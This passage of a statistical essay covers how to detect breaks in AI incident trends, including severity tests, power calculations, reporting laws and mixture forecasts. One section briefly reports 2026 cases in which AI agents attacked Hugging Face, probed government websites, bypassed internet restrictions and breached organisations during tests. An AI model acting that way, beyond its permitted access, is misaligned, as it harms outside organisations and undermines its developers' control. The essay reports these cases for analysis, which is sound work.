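Even a true eightfold rise would not establish a break in November 2022. When a series is growing, the later average will be higher wherever the analyst divides the data. Steady growth of 68% a year would also make the average for the last 23 months eight times the average for the first 107. To establish a break, the study would need to test whether one in November 2022 fits the data better than steady growth or a break at another date.

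The study has better evidence that the content of the reports changed. Words such as "facial", "police" and "self-driving" were typical of the earlier records, and "chatgpt", "hallucination" and "jailbreak" of the later ones. This suggests that new kinds of incident, or at least new kinds of news story, entered the database. Comparing average severity between the two periods would therefore mean comparing rather different mixtures of harm.

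### When disclosures bunch events together

Incidents can also appear to cluster suddenly because companies disclose them at about the same time. Several cases from 2026 show how far apart the dates of incidents and their disclosure can be. In these cases, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, reached systems outside their developers' control.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers incidents in tests dating back to April. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*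 (2026) and the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) report two further cases.

| Case | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models breached three organisations | From April | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July |
| OpenAI's agents probed US government websites | Summer | By 25 September |
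| An OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September |

An analyst who counts each affected organisation in the first two rows once, by date of disclosure, gets none from April to June and four in July, which looks like a jump. By date of event, the series starts in April, but she can't place every case exactly because Anthropic's three are spread over an unstated part of the spring and summer.

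One disclosure may also prompt others. After one company admits that its agents broke into another company's systems, other companies have a reason to search their own records and less reason to fear being the only one with bad news. The cases here don't show whether this happened, but if it did, incidents spread over many months would be disclosed close together.

Dating incidents by when they happened solves only part of the problem, because counts for the most recent months will still omit incidents that nobody has disclosed yet. Correcting for those omissions requires a typical delay between incident and disclosure, and these cases don't have one. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, while the earliest of Anthropic's incidents may have taken more than three months to become public.

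The number of incidents also depends on what the analyst treats as one event. METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but a database could reasonably record the whole attack as a single incident.

### Breaks that reporting laws will create

New laws will change how incidents are disclosed, on dates that analysts already know. The European Union's AI Act has two reporting duties, one for developers of the most capable general-purpose models and one for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models.

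| Law | Starting date | What companies must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems |

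The dates in the last row come from an amendment that delayed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date applies to uses such as hiring, and the second to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Article 73 may therefore create two artificial breaks eight months apart.

The definitions are narrow. Sidhu and colleagues explain that a serious incident under the EU law involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies must report within 2 days if infrastructure is affected, 10 days after a death, and 15 days otherwise. California's definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries after someone steals a model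 or its developer loses control of it. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that increases the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed. The normal reporting deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

These duties will create the clearest breaks in regulators' own files, where counts will rise from zero as soon as companies comply. The effect on public databases is harder to predict. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's rules don't require authorities to combine or publish the reports, and the US laws don't require public disclosure. SB 53 does provide for anonymised yearly summaries from 2027, so the public might not see a January 2026 change in reporting until a year or more later.

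If reports do reach public databases, they will change the recorded share of severe incidents more than the total number, because the laws mainly cover the worst cases. Suppose there are 90 mild incidents and 10 severe ones, and a database records 60% of each. It then contains 54 mild incidents and six severe ones, so its severe share is 10%, which is correct. If a new law leads to all 10 severe incidents being recorded and the number of recorded mild ones stays the same, the total rises from 60 to 64, while the severe share rises from 10% to 16%.

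Database maintainers could make a break caused by a reporting law easy to recognise by labelling each record that came to light because the law required a report. Analysts could then search for breaks with and without those records. If a rise in severity disappears when those records are excluded, the law probably caused it, although some severe incidents that would once have reached the news may now go to a regulator first.

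## Testing whether severity jumps while incidents build up slowly

Warnings about AI incidents often forecast both their number and their severity. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), for instance, predicts "more, and more severe" incidents soon. The number of incidents could follow a steady trend while their severity jumps. To test this possibility, an analyst has to compare it with simpler explanations of the same incident records.

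### Three hypotheses about severity

Suppose a database records 100, 200, 300 and 400 incidents in four successive years and misses the same share of incidents each year. The number of severe incidents each year then depends on the proportion of that year's incidents that are severe.

| Hypothesis | Severe share in years 1 to 4 | Severe incidents in years 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant severity | 4%, 4%, 4%, 4% | 4, 8, 12, 16 |
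| Gradual drift | 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% | 4, 10, 18, 28 |
| Step | 4%, 4%, 7%, 7% | 4, 8, 21, 28 |

The number of severe incidents rises every year in all three rows, and it quadruples even when severity is constant. To tell whether incidents are becoming more severe, an analyst therefore needs the share of incidents that are severe, not just the number.

"Slowly" also needs a definition, because the AIID's yearly count rose by 55% in 2025, which few people would call slow. In this test, it means that the count follows a trend without a break, however fast it rises.

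### How constant severity produces sudden records

Even if severity never changes, the worst incident on record can suddenly become much worse. This happens when losses have a heavy tail, which means that very large losses are rare but not negligible. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

(u ÷ x)^α

for any x above a minimum u. The tail exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare. If α is 1, losses ten times as large are a tenth as common. If α is 2, they are a hundredth as common.

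The worst loss among n incidents is typically around u × n^(1/α), the level that one incident in n exceeds. If the number of incidents grows tenfold, the typical worst loss therefore grows by a factor of 10^(1/α).

| Tail exponent | Typical maximum with ten times as many incidents | Median ratio of a new record to the old one | Chance that a new record is at least ten times the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
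| 2 | 3.2 times as large | 1.4 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 times as large | 2 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 100 times as large | 4 | 32% |

The last two columns follow from the same formula, because losses above the old record also have a Pareto distribution, with that record as the minimum. With an exponent of 1, one new record in ten is at least ten times the previous one. A record that large would look like a break in severity, even though the distribution has not changed.

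Growth in the number of incidents also makes recent records more likely. If the distribution of severity stays the same over time, every incident is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the worst one is recent equals the recent share of all incidents, whatever the shape of the tail. The AIID added 466 of its roughly 1,600 incident numbers in the twelve months to July 2026. If the distribution hadn't changed, there would be a 29% chance that its worst incident was among them.

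Average losses are also an unreliable measure. When the exponent is 1 or less, the Pareto distribution has no finite mean, so the average of a sample tends to grow with the sample's size, and one enormous loss can dominate it.

### Decisions to make before looking at the data

The analyst should first settle on one severity scale and save a copy of the ratings. *Incident Tracker* (2025), an update on the MIT tracker, reports that the tracker's severity scale changed from 0–10 to 1–5 in June 2025. The tracker's developer re-rated the whole data set to keep it consistent. Anyone who had joined old ratings to new ones would have found a break in June 2025 caused only by the change of scale.

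She also has to choose a threshold for severe harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), so she could count a rating of 4 or 5 as severe. If she uses each incident's highest rating in any category, adding categories can raise the share of severe incidents even when the harm is the same. Suppose each rating has an independent 1% chance of being 4 or 5, and each category has three ratings. With ten categories, 26% of incidents would have at least one such rating, compared with 32% with 13 categories.

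The next choice is what counts as one incident. *Whose Risks Count?* treats a harmful event or continuous episode as one incident and counts later lawsuits, fines and recalls as part of it. When it is unclear whether two records describe the same incident, the paper keeps them separate, because a wrong merge would erase an incident. This could inflate the severe share if severe incidents attract more duplicate records than others. If ten of 100 incidents are severe and three of those ten have a duplicate, the recorded severe share rises from 10% to 12.6% (13 of 103).

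Some records don't describe a harmful event. The 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm that Mengesha and colleagues found for 2025 include individual cases, summaries of many cases and three reports of safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful answers. A severity test needs a rule for each kind of record. Mengesha and colleagues recommend writing the question in a fixed form that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. Adding the severity threshold would make this form suitable for the test.

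Finally, the analyst should set a fixed period and date each incident by when it happened. AIID incident numbers follow the order in which editors add records, and Atherton (2026) warns in an *AI Incident Roundup* for the database that new records don't all describe recent events. One of the 108 added between November 2025 and January 2026 describes an event from 2020. Researchers can also misdate an event, as Abraham and colleagues do when they date Cruise's pedestrian accident to January 2023 in their severity analysis and to October 2023 elsewhere.

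### Separate models for frequency and severity

Total harm can rise because incidents become more frequent or because each one does more damage. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* splits the expected loss from one automated decision into three factors:

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that a failure causes harm × average loss when harm occurs

The first two factors determine how often harm occurs, and the third is severity. A test that uses only total losses can't separate frequency from severity.

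The analyst should therefore model the number of incidents and their severity separately. For the number, she can use a Poisson model, or a negative binomial model if the counts vary more than a Poisson model allows, and include exposure if she has a measure of it. For severity, she can model the share of incidents above the threshold. In each case she compares a constant, a smooth trend and a step. If the hypothesis is right, the smooth trend should fit frequency best and the step should fit severity best.

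Comparing only two periods, as Mengesha and colleagues do, can show that something rose but not whether it rose suddenly. Even four years of data may not be enough. If the step in the first table is real, its 1,000 incidents would favour a step over constant severity by a typical factor of about six. They would favour it over gradual drift by a factor of only 1.6, even if the analyst knew the exact shares each hypothesis predicts. Favouring a step over gradual drift by a factor of 20 would take about 6,300 incidents, so an analyst may be able to show that severity has risen long before she can show that it jumped.

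### Different models for ratings and losses

Because MIT's severity ratings are ordinal, the analyst should not average them. She can instead use ordinal regression, which models the odds that an incident is rated at or above each level. The usual version assumes that a change in severity multiplies all these odds by the same factor. The example below shows what happens if the odds double.

| Rating | Share in the first period | Share after the odds double |
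|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher | 50% | 67% |
| 3 or higher | 20% | 33% |
| 4 or higher | 4% | 8% |

This model uses every incident, so it can often detect when severity rises in general sooner than a test of the top levels alone. But if only the worst incidents become more frequent, the common factor will be close to 1 and the model may miss the change, so the analyst should also test the chosen threshold separately.

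If the records contain measured losses, such as dollars or deaths, she can use an extreme-value model. A standard choice is the generalised Pareto distribution, which describes how far losses exceed a high threshold:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses, and ξ determines how heavy the tail is. When ξ is positive, the tail exponent is 1/ξ. The analyst can test for a step in σ, in ξ, or in the share of incidents above the threshold.

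Estimating the tail of a loss distribution requires many large losses. In the simple Pareto case, the standard error of the estimated exponent is about the exponent divided by the square root of the number of losses. An analyst needs about 33 large losses in each period to distinguish an exponent of 1 from one of 2 with 80% power. If 4% of incidents exceed the threshold for a large loss, each period must contain more than 800 incidents. The losses also have to be in comparable units, and *Quantifying Automation Risk* points out that combining money lost, patient-days of harm and hours of downtime would require a common scale.

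### Simulated bias and statistical power

Changes in reporting can look like rising severity, so the analyst should test the whole procedure on simulated data before trusting it. She can simulate incidents with constant severity, remove a changing share of the mild ones, and count how often the procedure detects a step. If it detects one in 30% of the simulations, a step in the real data is weak evidence that severity jumped.

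She should also report the test's power, which is the chance that it detects a change of a stated size. To compare severe shares p₁ and p₂ in two equal periods, the number of incidents needed in each is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p is the average of the two shares. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 to 80% power.

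| Change in the severe share | Incidents needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 4% to 6% | About 1,860 |
| 4% to 8% | About 550 |
| 4% to 12% | About 180 |
| 1% to 2% | About 2,320 |

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 new incident IDs in the AI Incident Database for August to October 2025. The next three editions, which run through July 2026, list 108, 109 and 148. At that year's average pace, the database takes about 14 months to collect 550 incidents. Detecting a rise from 4% to 8% in the share of incidents that are severe would take about that many both before and after the change, or more than two years of data. It would take even more if the date of the change were unknown.

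Narrower categories take much longer. In the June 2026 export that Giudici and colleagues analysed, the whole privacy and security domain had only 112 incidents.

### The self-driving results

Abraham and colleagues did a small analysis of severity in their 75 self-driving incidents. They gave each severity level a weight, summed the weights by month and fitted a straight line to the monthly totals.

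| Level | Weight | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 |
| Minor | 3 | 39 |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 |
| Severe | 50 | 0 |

The weighted total rose by 0.011 a month (p = 0.078), and the raw count rose by 0.006 a month (reported p = 0.775). Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that incidents may be shifting towards higher impact while their number stays stable.

The slopes show that severity per incident did not increase. A severity-weighted total rises with the number of incidents even if severity is constant, so each slope should be compared with its own average. The count averaged 0.59 incidents a month and rose by about 1.0% of that average each month, while the weighted total averaged 1.41 and rose by about 0.8% of its average.

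The p-value for the count also looks wrong. Given the paper's reported variance, a slope of 0.006 over 128 months would have a standard error of about 0.002 and be clearly significant. The rise in the count is significant in another of the paper's models, with a p-value of 0.007.

The severity ratings are an even bigger problem, because they come from a field that measures impact on national security. Neither the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 nor the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018 is rated severe. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the field probably doesn't measure physical harm. Both incidents happened in the first half of the record, so giving each a weight of 50 would change the slope of the weighted total from +0.011 to about −0.006.

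Only three of the 75 incidents (4%) are rated substantial: the Cruise accident, the wildfire navigation case and the claims about Tesla's software. The 95% confidence interval for that share is about 1% to 11%. With about 37 incidents in each half of the record, a test would have at best roughly a 10% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 4% to 8%. At seven incidents a year, collecting 550 would take nearly 80 years.

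### What the MIT ratings show so far

The MIT tracker covers many more incidents, but its published results mostly don't separate severity from frequency. MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the number of incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories has risen every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Growth in the total number of incidents could explain much of that rise, even if the share of severe ones stayed the same. If total incidents had grown by 55% that year, as they did the following year, and severe ones had doubled, the severe share would have risen by only about 29%, for instance from 10% to 13%.

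MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the severity of toxic and malicious content has increased over seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year, which fits gradual drift better than a sudden jump. But the mix of incidents has also changed. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, and a faked video is more likely than a navigation error to be rated for malicious content. Severity in this category could therefore rise without any one kind of incident becoming worse. Comparing ratings within each kind of incident would help show whether incidents are becoming more severe or the mix is changing.

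The share of incidents classed as "unacceptable" under the EU AI Act has also risen every year since 2022, reaching 4% in 2025. This class describes the legal risk of a system's use, so an incident in it may have caused little harm.

None of these results tests whether a step fits better than a smooth trend, and the ratings may not be reliable enough for such a test. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two experts independently rated ten incidents in ten categories of harm. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31 by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

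Experts can agree on most ratings and still have a low kappa. Suppose two experts each rate the same 100 cases and call ten severe, but only four cases are on both lists. They agree on 88% of all ratings, but kappa is only 0.33 because most of the agreement is about mild cases. Of the 16 cases that at least one expert called severe, they agreed on only a quarter. This disagreement matters for a test that depends on the share of cases rated severe.

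Several language models agreed with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. This is encouraging for automation, but the standard is low and the sample was only ten incidents. Some models were also inconsistent. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the best on severity, but it repeated its own answers only 69% of the time on average across the five classifications tested, compared with 94% for Claude Opus 4.6. MIT plans a larger study and will re-rate the whole database with a new model and revised instructions, so current trends may change.

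Rating errors can hide a real jump in severity even if the error rates stay constant. Suppose the share of incidents that are severe doubles from 4% to 8%, while a classifier recognises 70% of severe incidents and wrongly labels 3% of the others as severe. The recorded share rises only from 5.7% to 8.4%. Detecting that rise with 80% power takes about 1,400 incidents per period, compared with 550 if there were no rating errors.

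### Nuclear accidents and wars

Researchers have tested similar hypotheses on records with measured losses. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compared the dollar costs of 175 nuclear incidents and accidents. Accidents costing more than $20 million became less frequent per reactor from the 1970s onwards, with a marked drop after Chernobyl in 1986.

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the median cost of a nuclear accident fell to less than a third of its earlier level, but the worst accidents became far more expensive. The tail of the cost distribution became extremely heavy, with an exponent of 0.5 to 0.6. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

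This is evidence that frequency and severity can change separately, although the heavy tail depends greatly on a few disasters. The usual ordinal regression could fail here because it estimates one common shift when there are two opposite changes. A test of the median would show only that accidents had become milder.

An apparent change in severity can be consistent with a constant process, as the history of war shows. *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (Clauset, 2018) analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, measuring severity by battle deaths. Very large wars were common between 1914 and 1945 and rare afterwards, and many scholars regard this decline as a lasting change.

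Clauset simulated wars with a constant rate and a constant distribution of severity. The tail exponent for large wars was about 0.53, so the simulations varied enormously. Both the violent period and the long peace after it were fairly ordinary outcomes in these simulations. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant evidence of a change.

A test on such variable data has little power, so this doesn't prove that the risk of a large war stayed constant. If losses from AI incidents have a similar tail, neither one disaster nor several quiet years would be good evidence of a break. MIT's scale can't show whether they do, because it gives every catastrophic incident a 5, whether the loss is the minimum for that level or a hundred times as much.

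### Whether minor incidents come first

Abraham and colleagues suggest that every serious incident may have less severe precursors, but they don't test this. If they are right, a rise in minor incidents could be an early sign of a jump in severity.

A simple correlation between one year's minor incidents and the next year's severe ones would be misleading. If minor incidents number 50, 100 and 200 in three successive years and severe ones number 2, 4 and 8, last year's minor incidents appear to predict this year's severe ones perfectly. The year alone would predict them equally well, because both series double every year.

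A better test would compare each product with itself. For each severe incident, the analyst checks whether the same product had a similar minor incident in the previous six months. She then does the same check for other six-month periods when the product had similar use but no severe incident followed. If minor incidents provide a warning, they should be more common in the periods before severe incidents.

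The analyst should count only minor incidents that were already public before the severe one. After a disaster, journalists often look for earlier problems with the same product. If she dates those problems by when they occurred, they will look like warnings, though nobody could have used them at the time. She can also check whether minor incidents are as common after a severe incident as before it. If they are, a period of higher risk or closer media attention may explain both the minor incidents and the severe one.

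The small number of severe incidents also limits this test. Suppose 30% of ordinary six-month periods contain a similar minor incident, compared with 60% of the periods before a severe one. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 20 severe incidents, even if the 30% rate were known exactly. The self-driving record has three incidents rated substantial and none rated severe.

### A matched test for forecasters

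Nobody appears to have tested whether forecasters are worse at predicting the severity of AI incidents than their number. To test this, researchers would ask the same people to forecast both for the same kind of incident in the same year.

Suppose a database has been recording about 100 system failures a year, of which 4% are severe. The severity question could be: "If the database records 100 failures next year, will at least seven be severe?" If the share stays at 4%, the probability of a yes is 11%. If it doubles to 8%, the probability is 70%. Because the question fixes the total at 100, an error in forecasting the number of failures doesn't affect the answer about severity.

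The matching question would be whether the total number of incidents will exceed a threshold. Researchers would extend the existing trend and set the threshold so that the total has an 11% chance of exceeding it if the trend continues. Without a break, "yes" would then be equally unlikely for both questions. Since the actual total will rarely be exactly 100, forecasters should also give the probability that a randomly chosen incident will be severe, which researchers can score whatever the total is.

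Before anyone makes a forecast, the researchers would have to settle on the classifier, the severity threshold and the date for downloading the final data. Human experts who don't know the forecasts should check a random sample of the ratings and every incident near the threshold. The researchers would then measure how much forecasters improve on assuming that the incident count continues its trend and that the share of severe incidents stays constant. If severity is harder to predict than the count, the improvement should be smaller for severity.

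The main obstacle is the small number of incidents. If the AIID keeps adding incidents at its recent pace and each domain keeps its share of the June 2026 export, only four domains would receive more than 50 incidents a year. That gives four pairs of questions a year, or 40 in a decade, and one change in AI could affect several pairs at once. The OECD's monitor collects far more incidents and could support more questions, but researchers would first need to rate the incidents' severity consistently.

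## Writing forecasts that allow for a break

A typical forecast extends a trend and puts a range around it. The range covers ordinary scatter but leaves out the chance that the trend will end. A mixture forecast includes that chance, and a forecaster can build one in five steps:

1. Forecast the outcome if the trend continues, with a range based on past errors.
2. Forecast the outcome if a break occurs, usually with a wider range.
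3. Estimate the break rate, for instance from how often similar series have jumped.
4. Average the two forecasts, using the break rate as the weight on the second.
5. Write down in advance what evidence would change the weights, and by how much.

### A worked example

Suppose the best score on a test has been rising by an average of 15 points a year, with a standard deviation of 3. A forecaster thinks that a break would bring a gain of about 30 points, with a standard deviation of 6, and that the break rate is 10%. She wants to estimate the probability that next year's gain will exceed 25 points.

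If both forecasts follow bell curves, that probability is about 0.04% if the trend continues and 80% if it breaks. The mixture gives

0.9 × 0.04% + 0.1 × 80% ≈ 8%

Almost all of the 8% comes from the break, so the answer depends heavily on the break rate.

| Break rate | Median gain | Chance of a gain above 25 | Gain with a 5% chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0 | 0.04% | 19.9 |
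| 2% | 15.1 | 1.6% | 20.6 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 8% | 30.0 |
| 20% | 15.9 | 16% | 34.0 |

The median hardly changes, but the chance of a gain above 25 points rises tenfold as the break rate goes from 2% to 20%. Publishing only the median would therefore hide what she believes about breaks. The guess about the size of the break matters less here. If a break would add 25 points instead of 30, the 8% chance would fall to 5%.

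A forecaster who can't choose between a 2%, 10% and 20% yearly chance of a break can average them, which gives 10.7% for a single year. Over longer periods, she should run the calculation for each rate and then average the results. For ten years without a break, this gives a 42% chance, while using 10.7% for every year would give 32%.

The 0.04% is also less certain than it looks. If she estimated the standard deviation of 3 from only five past gains, a Student t distribution would be more appropriate than a bell curve, and the probability would be about 1.5%.

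Widening a single bell curve is a poor substitute for a mixture. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the 10% mixture (16.5 and 5.7) gives only a 0.8% chance of a gain above 30, compared with 5% in the mixture. It also raises the chance of a gain below 10 from 4% to 12.5%, although nothing in the forecaster's reasoning made a slowdown more likely.

### Deciding in advance what would change the weights

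Suppose the forecaster will see a new score halfway through the year. If the trend continues, she expects a gain of 7.5 points by then, with a standard deviation of 2.1. If a break occurred at the start of the year, she expects a gain of 15 points, with a standard deviation of 4.2. She can then use Bayes' rule to calculate how each possible score should change the probability of a break.

| Gain by mid-year | Starting from 2% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 20% |
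|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 11% |
| 12 | 7% | 29% | 48% |
| 14 | 52% | 86% | 93% |

A gain of 10 points is a third above the trend but lowers the probability of a break, because a break would usually have produced a larger gain. Without this table, the forecaster might well have treated it as an early sign of a break. At all three starting rates, a gain of 14 points makes a break more likely than not, so people who disagreed in January should largely agree by July.

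### Questions that depend on a scenario

Forecasters can also give separate answers for different futures. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

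The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for progress in AI capabilities by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Respondents estimated the probability of each scenario and forecast the US economy both under each scenario and overall.

Every group considered rapid progress the least likely scenario. Economists gave it an average probability of 14%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The table shows median forecasts of yearly economic growth for 2045–2049 and of the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050.

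| Group | Growth, overall | Growth, if rapid | Labour force share, overall | Labour force share, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The groups' overall forecasts were close together, but their forecasts for rapid progress differed more. Disagreement within each group was larger than the differences between groups. For example, a quarter of economists gave slow progress a probability below 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

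The economists' overall growth forecasts are consistent with their forecasts for each scenario, although the overall forecasts look cautious for people who mostly expect substantial progress in AI. For 2025–2029, the median economist forecast growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the economists' average probabilities gives about 2.5%, which matches their overall forecast.

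For 11% to 21% of economists, depending on the question, the range around the overall forecast was too narrow to be consistent with the probability they had given to rapid progress. In the worked example, a 10% chance of a break that doubles the gain from 15 points to 30 produces a standard deviation of 4.5 by itself, so nobody who believes in that chance can consistently give an overall standard deviation of 4. Karger and colleagues dropped inconsistent answers from their analysis of disagreement, although some of the inconsistencies may have come from the curves they fitted.

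That analysis separated economists' disagreement about AI from their disagreement about its effects. For growth up to 2030, disagreement about outcomes within a scenario made up 16.1% of the total variance, and disagreement about which scenario will occur made up 0.3%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Better forecasts of AI capability would therefore do little to resolve the disagreement about growth. A break in capability need not cause a break in the economy, so a forecaster needs to estimate the link between them separately.

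The method has several problems. Each scenario combines mental work with robotics, so two people who chose "rapid" may have imagined different kinds of AI. The rapid scenario also covers everything from progress that barely qualifies to progress far beyond that. Respondents saw charts of past data, which may have pulled their forecasts towards historical values. If rapid progress doesn't occur by 2030, nobody will be able to score the forecasts that assumed it.

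The scenarios also describe levels of capability rather than breaks, so a steep but steady trend could lead to the rapid scenario, and a slow trend followed by a break could lead to the moderate one. Sempere worries more broadly that scenario planning can assume, even more strongly than ordinary forecasting, that people know roughly what the future will look like. Letting respondents assign a probability to "none of these" would at least show how much they doubt the list.

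### Early-warning signs

In some systems, the data may show when a break is near, which would let a forecaster rely less on a guessed break rate. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues explain in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. For example, a lake that once cleared within weeks of a storm might take months.

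In the simplest model, each deviation from the normal level is a fraction a of the previous one plus a new random shock. The fraction a is the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles the one before. The variance of the deviations is

variance of the shocks ÷ (1 − a²)

As recovery slows, the autocorrelation *a* approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit. Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the variance about four times as large, even if the shocks stay the same size. Rising variance and rising autocorrelation are therefore possible warnings of a tipping point.

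There is some evidence that autocorrelation and variance rise before abrupt shifts. Scheffer and colleagues cite a study that found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the abrupt climate changes it examined, and another in which the variance of a patient's brain signals rose minutes before an epileptic seizure. They also acknowledge that an outside shock can cause a shift without warning, and that the signs can appear by chance.

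Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, object to testing early warning signs, such as rising variance or autocorrelation, only on systems known to have changed. They simulated animal populations under constant conditions, so none was approaching a tipping point. Of these, 266 collapsed after falling by chance below the level from which they could recover. Many of the collapsed populations had shown the signs beforehand, more strongly than identical populations that survived.

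A stable population tends to return to its normal size, so it collapses by chance only through a quick run of bad luck. Such a run makes neighbouring values similar and increases their spread. A researcher who studied only the collapsed populations would fall into another form of the outcome-selection trap, concluding that the warning signs had worked when there had been no gradual change to detect.

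A second paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012), measured how often the signs detect an approaching tipping point. Boettiger and Hastings fitted two models to each of three data sets, one model of a stable system and one of a system nearing a tipping point. They simulated 500 series from each model and checked how well two methods could tell the stable series from the others. One method was based on rising variance, and the other compared how well the two models fitted each series. The table shows the share of approaching transitions that each method detected when it raised false alarms in 5% of stable series.

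| Data | Measurements | Rising variance | Comparing two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5% | 100% |

Rising variance did no better than chance even with 121 measurements, detecting 5% of transitions with a 5% false-alarm rate. Comparing the two models worked much better, but the test favoured this method because the simulated data came from those same models.

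Results from real lakes are also discouraging. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, studied long plankton records from nine lakes. They classified only four of the 18 series as having passed a tipping point of the kind the theory describes. Most warning signs did no better than chance, and a machine learning method also performed poorly.

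### Whether AI series are long enough

AI capability series are too short for these methods. Epoch AI's two frontiers contain 23 models in total, while each lake had between 97 and 342 monthly measurements. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* adds that measurements must be frequent enough to show how a system recovers from small disturbances, but new AI records come at irregular intervals, often months apart.

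The main problem, which more data would not solve, is that the theory describes a system that keeps returning to a normal level, whereas AI capability has been growing, and a series of record scores can never fall. Each score also comes from a different model, so there is no single system whose recovery could slow down. Researchers would need a reason to expect such a tipping point before they could treat rising variance in benchmark scores as a warning.

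Incident counts provide more data. Abraham and colleagues' deepfake series has 103 monthly counts, almost as many measurements as the ice core. But the variance of a count normally rises with its average. If incidents occur independently, a series that grows from 2 to 13 a month will also have about 6.5 times the variance, even without a tipping point. Bursts of news coverage can raise autocorrelation too, because a famous case leads reporters to look for similar ones in the following months.

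### Forecasting incident counts

Forecasters can still extend the trend in incident counts. A January 2026 forecast was that the AIID would record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. That means growth of 43% to 62% a year over five years, compared with a rise of 55% in 2025.

The forecast uses Poisson regression and assumes that the expected number of recorded incidents grows by a constant percentage each year, except that the growth rate can change once, in 2021, when incidents began to rise markedly. The model gives extra weight to recent years. A second model divides the total among types of risk, and repeated simulations with slightly different assumptions produce a 90% range.

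The forecasters tested the method on 2022 to 2024, using only earlier data for each prediction. It didn't always beat a simple extension of the recent average, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. Beating that average is a weak test, because a recent average always lags behind a growing count. A rule that extended the latest percentage growth would have been harder to beat.

The model includes the change of 2021 because its makers had already seen it, but it assigns no probability to another. If another break came, the first data after it would also distort the model's estimates. Suppose incidents grow by 50% a year for five years, but a change in reporting doubles the fifth count and all later ones. A constant-growth line fitted to the logarithms of the five counts would put growth at 72% a year. Its forecast for five years later would be about 50% too high, even though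 true growth had never changed. Giving the newest year extra weight would make the error larger.

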